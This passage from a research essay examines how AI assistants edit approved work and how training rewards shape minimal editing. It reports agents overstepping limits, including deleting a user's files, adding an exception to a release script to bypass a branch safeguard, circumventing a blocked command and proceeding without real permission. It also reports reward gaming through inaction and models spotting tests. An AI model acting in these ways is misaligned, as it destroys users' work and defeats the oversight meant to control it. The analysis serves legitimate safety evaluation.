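| Who made the edits | Definitions removed | Definitions modified | Median size of a modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,913 | 6,975 | 20 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 408 | 6,178 | about 150 characters |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 618 | 4,876 | 84 characters |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 1,394 | 103 characters |

People removed 8 to 86 times as many definitions as the agents. When people modified a definition, they usually changed only a few characters, and they often edited several connected definitions at once. The agents mostly inserted larger blocks of text in isolated places. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions that agents modified had unfinished steps, compared with 19% for people.

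Mathematicians sometimes leave these gaps on purpose because they expect to restate the theorem, so filling them isn't always as useful as it looks. Between 25% and 48% of the unfinished definitions that the agents chose to edit were later restated, which might have made a proof of the old statement useless.

The counts exaggerate how much people deleted, because Gyevnár and DeDeo counted each renamed definition as one deletion and one addition. They also prompted for progress towards completion, which doesn't encourage an agent to delete material. Much of the material was unfinished, so an agent that left it alone wasn't necessarily protecting a verified result.

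The comparison shows what mathematicians do with their own projects, which may differ from what they want a delegate to do. Someone who deletes a lemma knows the plan for the rest of the proof and has the authority to change it, and might be furious to find that an agent had deleted it overnight. But an agent that almost never deletes anything leaves that work to people, so it could help by listing the definitions that no longer seem useful.

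### Writers and their own voice

An edit can leave every fact intact and still make the text sound like somebody else, and prose has no test suite to catch this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 people who could use an AI model however they liked, and the other 45 had to write without one.

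About half of the people with access to the AI used it to generate little or none of their text. The heavy users rated their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so some of these differences may have existed beforehand. For example, someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more inclined to let a model write the essay.

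The second part of the study is closer to an assistant's job of editing existing work. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three small AI models, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to making only minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

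The students' revisions shifted the meaning of their essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The students typically changed their use of any type of word by less than 5%.

One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the sentence contradicted itself. A busy author could easily miss that change among the grammar corrections.

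The models may have made some of their changes to follow the expert's comments, which covered content as well as wording. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because the models changed the emotional tone even more when they worked without them.

Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice helps somewhat. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rewrote every story three times, with instructions to improve it, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The study measured 13 features of style, such as sentence length and the use of contractions.

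When simply asked to improve the text, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. One heartbroken writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken". Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, but 85% of the changes still went in the same direction as before. The request limited embellishment more than loss, reducing the increase in emotional words by about 55% but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

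These rewrites were requested, so they show how well a model stays within a limit during a task, not how often it makes unrequested edits. Van Nuenen also measured only the texts and didn't ask the writers what they thought, so some of them might have preferred the extra commas.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether rewriting preserves meaning. According to an automatic measure, the rewritten stories stayed close in meaning to the originals, whereas the essays in the other study shifted noticeably. This may be partly because the essays argued for a position and the stories didn't. A general similarity score can also stay high when an edit reverses a single claim, because nearly all the words are the same.

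### Why authors and readers can disagree

The author knows what a text should say and will have to stand by it. An outside reader can judge whether the text is clear, but not whether it expresses what the author thinks.

Suppose a director writes to the board, "We should hit this forecast if the big customers stay", and an assistant changes this to "We are confident of meeting this forecast". Outside readers might well prefer the second version because it is shorter and sounds more assured. The director could reasonably object that the edit removed the warning about customers. Those readers would still rate the edit a success, which is a problem if a company uses such ratings to train its models.

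Writers often choose the polished version too. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then produced its own version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the issue. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own paragraph.

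Writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%. Just over half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better. Separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the AI versions as clearer and much more informative. This is good evidence that many people like AI edits to their writing, and that an assistant that never improved anything would disappoint them.

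The readers also thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions and were more confident. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases. When the model edited a full paragraph instead of writing one from a rating, the effects on readers' impressions were about half as large.

Writers may not have noticed that the AI had made their opinions stronger. To test this, Röttger and colleagues showed another group general warnings, such as that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings made no reliable difference to how often people edited the text or preferred it, but they didn't point out the sentences where a writer's opinion had become stronger. A change note such as "this now sounds more certain than your version" might work better, but the study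 didn't test one.

People can also misjudge how much of their own style is left. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits made the drafts sound more like the participants' own writing, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI text on an automatic measure of style. The participants thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as what they had written alone. If someone is happy to read the vows aloud, it isn't obvious that the automatic measure should count for more than their own judgment.

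Outside readers disagree about what good writing is. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by expert writers with passages by AI models given only instructions and examples. Readers with postgraduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages. General readers preferred the AI passages for quality, although they agreed with each other little more than chance. A company would therefore get opposite answers depending on which group it asked.

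### Testing the effect of a sign-off

No participants in these user studies were told that someone had already approved the work. The programmers solved open problems and the writers produced new texts. Pull requests come closest to this situation because they change code that a project has already accepted, but the studies didn't compare them with similar changes to unapproved code. The results therefore can't show whether people want an assistant to be more careful with approved work than with a draft.

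Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text can affect how people edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know the source of scientific abstracts thought the AI-written ones were closer to ready and planned to change them less. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), editors with at least a master's degree who knew that an abstract came from AI replaced more words and restructured less than those who didn't know the source. Knowing that a person had written it had the opposite effect.

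A similar experiment could vary whether the earlier work had been approved. Researchers could give finance staff identical copies of a workbook in which an AI assistant has updated an exchange rate. They would tell half the participants that the previous version was a draft, and the other half that the finance director had approved it last month.

Each participant would also see one unrequested change, which could be a harmless simplification, the correction of a real mistake, or a plausible "correction" that makes a correct figure wrong. The assistant would already have made the change and listed it in a note for some participants, and would only suggest it to others. The researchers would record whether participants kept or accepted the change, what they said about the assistant, how long they spent, and how many mistakes remained in the final workbook.

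If people reject more simplifications when work is labeled as signed off, but accept just as many real corrections, they are using the label sensibly. If they also reject more real corrections, the label is leading them to keep mistakes. Even if the label makes no difference, the assistant still wouldn't have permission to edit approved work.

The experiment would need many more people than the small observational studies had. If participants keep 60% of simplifications in a draft, the experiment would need about 770 people, each judging one simplification, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in approved work. Showing that the label affects simplifications and corrections differently would take roughly four times as many people. Researchers should also tell participants which changes were mistakes and then question them again, since someone who was pleased with a figure may feel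 differently about the assistant after learning it was wrong.

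## Training models to respect sign-off

Training can change a model's default behavior, and the main experiments on smaller edits use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever raises its reward. Respect for a finance director's approval is hard to score directly, so researchers reward something easier to measure, such as a short edit or a passed test. A model can earn those rewards and still handle an approval badly.

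### Rewarding small repairs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 Python programs that they had damaged with one to ten bugs each. The model wrote 16 repairs for every program. A repair that passed the tests earned

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

and a repair that failed earned −0.2.

In the earlier shipping-fee example, the repair that changed only the minus sign has an excess of 0 and scores 0.1. The repair that also added a check for negative quantities has an excess of about 0.45 and scores about −0.35. Leaving the bug in place scores −0.2, so a working repair scores lower than a failed one once its excess passes 0.3.

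Users probably don't share that ranking. Someone with a broken program would usually rather have a bulky repair than none, and can trim it later. Some bulky repairs are also valid alternative fixes.

The argument for the ranking is that a failed test is visible, while a rewrite that passes may hide a new fault in code that used to work. If people have approved a function and rely on it, a visible failure may do less harm than a hidden fault. But this reward doesn't favour leaving the function alone, because a failed repair scores −0.2 whether the model changed nothing or rewrote everything.

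The ranking also matters less than it seems to, because training compares each repair with the others for the same program. Suppose 12 of 16 repairs fail and four pass with an excess of 0.35. The average score is −0.2125, so the failures are slightly above average and training makes them more likely. If one of the four passing repairs is exact instead, the average rises to about −0.19, which puts the failures below average and the exact repair far above it.

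The reward therefore favours failure only when the model finds no small repair, and every bug in this experiment had one. In ordinary work a fixed cut-off would be riskier, because the smallest adequate edit may be large and nobody knows its size in advance. Scoring failures at −1 would remove the problem. The excess is always below 1, so every working repair would score higher than every failure.

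The trained model doesn't seem to have learned to leave bugs unrepaired. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 400 programs with 20 types of bug that weren't in its training data. It repaired 78.2% of the programs, with an average excess of 0.050. A model rewarded only for passing the tests repaired 73.5%, with an average excess of 0.189. Rewarding only small edits worked nearly as well as the full reward, but largely because the smallest edit in this data was also the correct one.

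#### Other ways to train the same model

Zhu and colleagues also tried three other methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce reference answers, which here were the known smallest repairs. In the second method, a variant of the first, the model wrote eight repairs for each program and trained on the three smallest that worked. *Direct preference optimization* trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Here the better one was the smallest working repair of the eight, and the worse one was the largest.

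| Training method | Familiar bug types repaired | New bug types repaired | Average excess, new types | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Reproducing its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preferring small repairs to large ones | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

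The general coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the model scored 32.6% before training. The model trained to reproduce reference repairs did very well on familiar bugs, but it repaired fewer than half of the new ones and lost almost half of its general coding score. Its very low average for excess editing is misleading because the average includes only repairs that worked. The model trained on preferences repaired about two more of the 400 new bugs than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but it made larger edits and lost some general ability.

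Reinforcement learning worked almost as well when the researchers trained only a *LoRA adapter*, a small add-on that leaves the original parameters unchanged. The model with the largest adapter they tried repaired 79.7% of the new bugs, and its average excess was 0.051. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference a model can learn, rather than a new coding skill.

The preference also carried over to another programming language, Java. Zhu and colleagues tested the models on real bugs, each confined to a single method (a named block of code). Training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average excess from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs it repaired barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the share repaired from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models failed to repair most of the bugs, so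 the edit sizes come from relatively few working repairs.

### Multiplying size by success

Zhong and colleagues used a different reward in CROCODIL, their training method for models that edit each other's code. It multiplies two scores. The similarity score compares the model's edit with the one a developer made for the same task:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size)

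Edit size here is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). An edit as large as the developer's has a similarity of 0.75, and an edit that changes nothing has a similarity of almost exactly 1.

The execution score gives 0.2 if the code compiles into a program that can run. It gives up to 0.4 for still passing tests that the function passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for passing tests that it failed before. Passing the second group shows that the edit added the new behaviour.

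Adding the two scores would treat some edits very differently from multiplying them.

| Edit | Similarity | Execution | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same size as the developer's | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Correct, twice as many characters and lines | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Same size as the developer's, doesn't build | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| No change, doesn't build | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
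| No change, builds and passes only the old tests | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

An unchanged function can fail to build because the code around it has changed. If the reward adds its components, a model that can't get the function to build scores higher by leaving it unchanged than by trying to fix it. Multiplying the components gives a score of 0 in both cases.

But the product still gives 0.6 to an unchanged function that builds and passes the old tests, even though the task isn't done. A correct edit with about 42% more characters and 42% more lines than the developer's scores slightly below 0.6. One remedy would be to multiply the two test scores and drop the credit for building, so that an edit that adds none of the new behaviour gets no reward. But a weak model might then rarely get any reward, and so have little to learn from.

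Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, the model that edited most heavily in their study, on 355 tasks. On code by Qwen3.5 35B, its average edit size fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the share of tasks on which it passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. It also passed more often on code by the three other models, but on code it had written itself, the number of tasks it passed fell from 19 to 16 of 79.

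Part of the drop in edit size came from tasks that the model didn't complete. On Qwen's code, when both the original and the trained model passed every test, the average edit size fell only from 0.31 to 0.22. The trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of all cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity score, which makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't make the edit.

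Their examples show both effects. When asked to support a new type of processor, the original model invented a data type with invalid syntax, so the code didn't build, while the trained model added only the necessary case. When asked to replace one error type with another throughout a function, the original model did so, but the trained model kept the old type and added an unrelated change. A similarly trained model might update the exchange rate on the assumptions sheet but leave the old rate of 1.08 typed into the cost formula.

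### Tests that must keep passing

The old tests in CROCODIL's reward are *regression tests*, which check that an edit hasn't broken something that worked. They take little effort to use in training because software can run them before the edit, record which ones pass, and run them again afterwards.

CROCODIL treats the old tests as one part of the score, so new behaviour can make up for old behaviour that the edit breaks. An edit the same size as the developer's that adds everything requested but breaks 40% of the old tests scores 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63, slightly more than leaving the function unchanged. That trade would be unacceptable for most approved work. A trainer could instead set the reward to 0 if any old test fails.

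With a rule that strict, the tests must be chosen carefully. If a test checks that the forecast shows a profit of $16.2 million, the exchange-rate update should make it fail. Zhong and colleagues took tests from the project as it stood after the developer's real change, so the tests already matched the intended behaviour. A trainer using tests from before the change would have to identify which ones the request should affect.

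Their tests ran an average of 87.9% of the lines in the developer's version of each function, much more than the EDIT-Bench tests described earlier. But even complete tests of behaviour allow a lot of unrequested editing. If the assistant rebuilds the shipping formula without changing any price, every test will pass. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing tests, its edits still had almost four times the excess of those made by the model trained with the full reward.

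Regression tests can also preserve a defect, because they record what the work did when it was approved, which may not be what the director wanted. If somebody generates the expected results from the approved forecast, the tests will include the profit based on 2% customer losses. A model trained to keep those tests passing would learn to preserve that figure whether or not it is right.

### Learning not to undo a user's edits

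OpenAI used a signal closer to a principal's decision. It had noticed that its Codex coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the job. For example, an agent told to "reset the branch" can run a command that deletes the user's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a remedy that the company also used for later models. During training, a second model played a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company also added instructions for that model to its command-line product, telling it to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

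OpenAI tests whether its models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but also reports a harder test in which agents had to clean up after long jobs in files that other people were changing.

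| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved user work during cleanup | Undid its own work perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test and got worse on the second. Leaving a user's edit alone while writing code is evidently a different skill from working out, hours later, which changes belong to the user. OpenAI then trained its agents directly on the second task by having them undo their own changes after long jobs while protecting simulated user work. GPT-5.5 did much better, scoring 0.57, but that is still poor when users' files are at risk.

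The rise from 0.76 to 0.88 doesn't measure the effect of the simulated user, because both models were trained with one and they differed in other ways. OpenAI also explains in its GPT-5.6 system card that it tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting people's work without needing those prompts.

That card also reports how often a model avoided overwriting users' changes, and how often it did so while completing the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 on the first measure and 0.44 on the second, so in roughly 39% of cases it left the user's work intact but didn't complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44. Publishing only the first score would make both models look much more useful than they were.

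GPT-5.6 protected users' edits better, but in separate tests of coding tasks, OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, though the rates were low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a complaint from a developer, Joey Kudish, who said the model completed his task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested and began deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. This is one user's account, and eWeek says nobody has confirmed that a single flaw is behind such reports.

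A user's edit during the job is not a sign-off. The user may have made it in a hurry, and it may prevent the agent from doing what the user requested, as in SWE-Touch. OpenAI's published description doesn't mention any difference in reward between preserving a good edit and preserving a harmful one. The training does establish a useful habit of not undoing the user's changes without asking.

#### Training a model to ask

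OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trained Astra to follow a confirmation policy. This is a set of written instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages.

OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without the policy in its instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases, including destructive actions in 2.9%. Astra's figures were 3.4% and 0.0%. Adding the policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, to 8.0%, and Astra's slightly, to 3.0%. With the policy, neither model took a destructive action.

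Astra also respected refusals better. In Codex, a second model can review a risky command and block it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra's training couldn't have included it.

In a simulation based on real work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and release them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the release script and tried to use it. The user had asked for the release, but the conversation doesn't show that they could set aside the company's review rule. Serious overreach was rare, with 34 cases in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

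### What raters can see

Companies also train models on people's preferences. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. This is useful for qualities that no test can measure, such as whether a report is clear.

Training on human ratings may also teach a model to do too much. A rater might compare two updated forecasts, one with only the new exchange rate and one that also has a simpler shipping formula and a new chart. The second looks like more work for the same request. The rater doesn't have to check the new formula, explain the chart to the board or get the director's approval again, so the rating leaves out most of the disadvantages of the extra changes.

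Training can amplify a mild preference. If 60% of raters prefer a version with an added chart, adding one will earn a higher reward on average, and a model that maximizes the reward may add a chart almost every time, including for the 40% who didn't want it.

OpenAI describes a similar problem in HealthBench, a test that scores medical answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so developers could raise scores by making answers longer but no more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On the professional version, this lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8, with answers averaging 3,818 characters. HealthBench is a test and not a training method, but ratings of edited work could have the same weakness.

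The problem is what raters compare, not preference training. When Zhu and colleagues marked the smaller of two working repairs as better, preference training produced fairly small edits. A company could show raters the request, the approved version and a list of every change, and ask which changes they would accept. Ideally, the raters would include people who have to maintain the work.

### What these rewards leave out

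Zhu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and OpenAI describe editing rewards that do not depend on whether anyone has approved the existing work. An edit to a signed-off forecast earns the same score as the same edit to a draft that a model wrote five minutes ago. OpenAI's confirmation policy does involve approval, but of actions the agent is about to take, not of work that somebody has already accepted.

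Suppose the assistant updates both exchange rates in the forecast and also changes customer losses from 2% to 5%. If the workbook contains 1,000 tokens, the extra change adds 0.001 to the edit distance, and the reward used by Zhu and colleagues falls from 0.1 to 0.099. The regional totals still match, and the assistant hasn't reverted anything a user did during the job. The edit is nearly perfect by all of these measures, even though the assistant has replaced a figure the director approved.

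If the assistant leaves the 2% alone, it earns the same reward whether it tells the director about the three years of 5% losses or says nothing, because these rewards score only the edited work, not the accompanying note. Training of this kind gives a model no reason to put effort into writing a good note. It could produce an assistant that changes very little and lets serious mistakes stand.

A reward for respecting sign-off would need the approval record as an input. Trainers could create files in which some parts have a valid approval and others are drafts. They would give full credit for requested and necessary changes in both, and subtract much more for an unrequested change to an approved part than for the same change to a draft. They would also plant defects and reward the model for reporting them, with a small penalty for each false alarm.

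Using an adapter might be simpler. Zhong and colleagues point out that users can load theirs only for the tasks that need it. A company's software could read the approval record and load an adapter trained for small edits whenever a file has been signed off. The model wouldn't have to interpret the record, but it would still need separate training to report defects, and it might miss necessary changes, as Olmo3 did.

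### A paired test for models

Researchers can test whether a model responds to an approval by giving it two copies of the same work that differ only in the approval mark. The test proposed earlier for people used the same idea, but it is easier to run on models because the same model can do both versions with no memory of the other.

Each pair could contain two identical workbooks. One has an attached record showing that the finance director approved this version on 12 November. The other has an equally long record showing that the director has not yet reviewed it. Both come with the same request to update the exchange rate to 1.12 and simplify any formulas that nobody has signed off.

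The request includes permission to simplify unapproved formulas so that the correct behaviour depends on the mark. If the request were only to update the rate, a careful model would leave the shipping formula alone in both copies, and the test would show no difference even though the model had done nothing wrong.

| What the model should do | Draft | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Update both exchange rates | Yes | Yes |
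| Simplify the shipping formula | Yes | No |
| Report the mismatch in customer losses | Yes | Yes |

A model that ignores the approval mark will treat the shipping formula the same way in both copies. A model that treats approved work as untouchable may miss the 1.08 typed into the approved cost formula. A model that takes approval as proof of correctness will report the customer losses in the draft but not in the approved copy. This last mistake is the most dangerous because the director most needs the warning when the board is already using the forecast.

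Researchers should compare the two runs in each pair. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the model simplifies the formula only in the draft 60 times, only in the approved copy 20 times, and does the same in both 120 times. The mark then lowers the rate of simplification by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points. A model's behaviour also varies between runs, so researchers should run some pairs with identical marks to measure how often it differs by chance.

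Researchers should keep some forms of approval out of training and use them only for testing. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on reference repairs scored 93.2% on familiar bugs but only 45.8% on new ones. A model trained only on approved cover sheets might similarly miss an approval in an email or a pull request.

The files also need to look like real work. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognizes an approval test might be more careful than it would be on a real task.

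### Gaming the reward

If a reward gives too much weight to restraint, a model can earn it by doing very little. Olmo3's unchanged functions and GPT-5.6 Sol's gap between 0.83 and 0.44 illustrate this risk, even if neither model was deliberately exploiting its score. Trainers can reduce the problem by giving no credit for restraint until the requested job is done. They also then need a separate reward for reporting that a job can't be done within the permitted limits, or the model will have a reason to exceed them.

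Training a model to defer to approvals also makes it easier to mislead, because anyone can type "approved". A careless employee could protect a bad figure by writing "signed off, do not change" beside it. Someone could also forge an approval to authorize a change, such as a comment saying the director has agreed to 5%. Trainers should therefore include invalid approvals of different kinds in the training examples, such as a record for an earlier version or a sign-off by someone without authority. In these cases, the model should tell the user that it can't confirm the approval and leave the disputed part alone until somebody answers.

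Companies already train models to resist instructions planted in files and web pages. Gray Swan, a security company, estimated that such attacks would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios if the attacker had 15 attempts at each, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a forged approval may contain only a false claim about what someone decided, with no instruction, so a model can ignore every planted instruction and still accept the approval as real.

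A model can also ask for approval and then proceed without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The institute doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated affected this behaviour. Rewarding a model for asking, without checking that it waits for a valid answer, could encourage the same behaviour.

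Software outside the model can do some of the checking more reliably. It can compare the file's hash with the one in the approval record, confirm that the approver's account has the right permissions, and give the model the result through a channel that text in the workbook can't alter. The model would still have to work out which parts of the forecast the director meant to approve.
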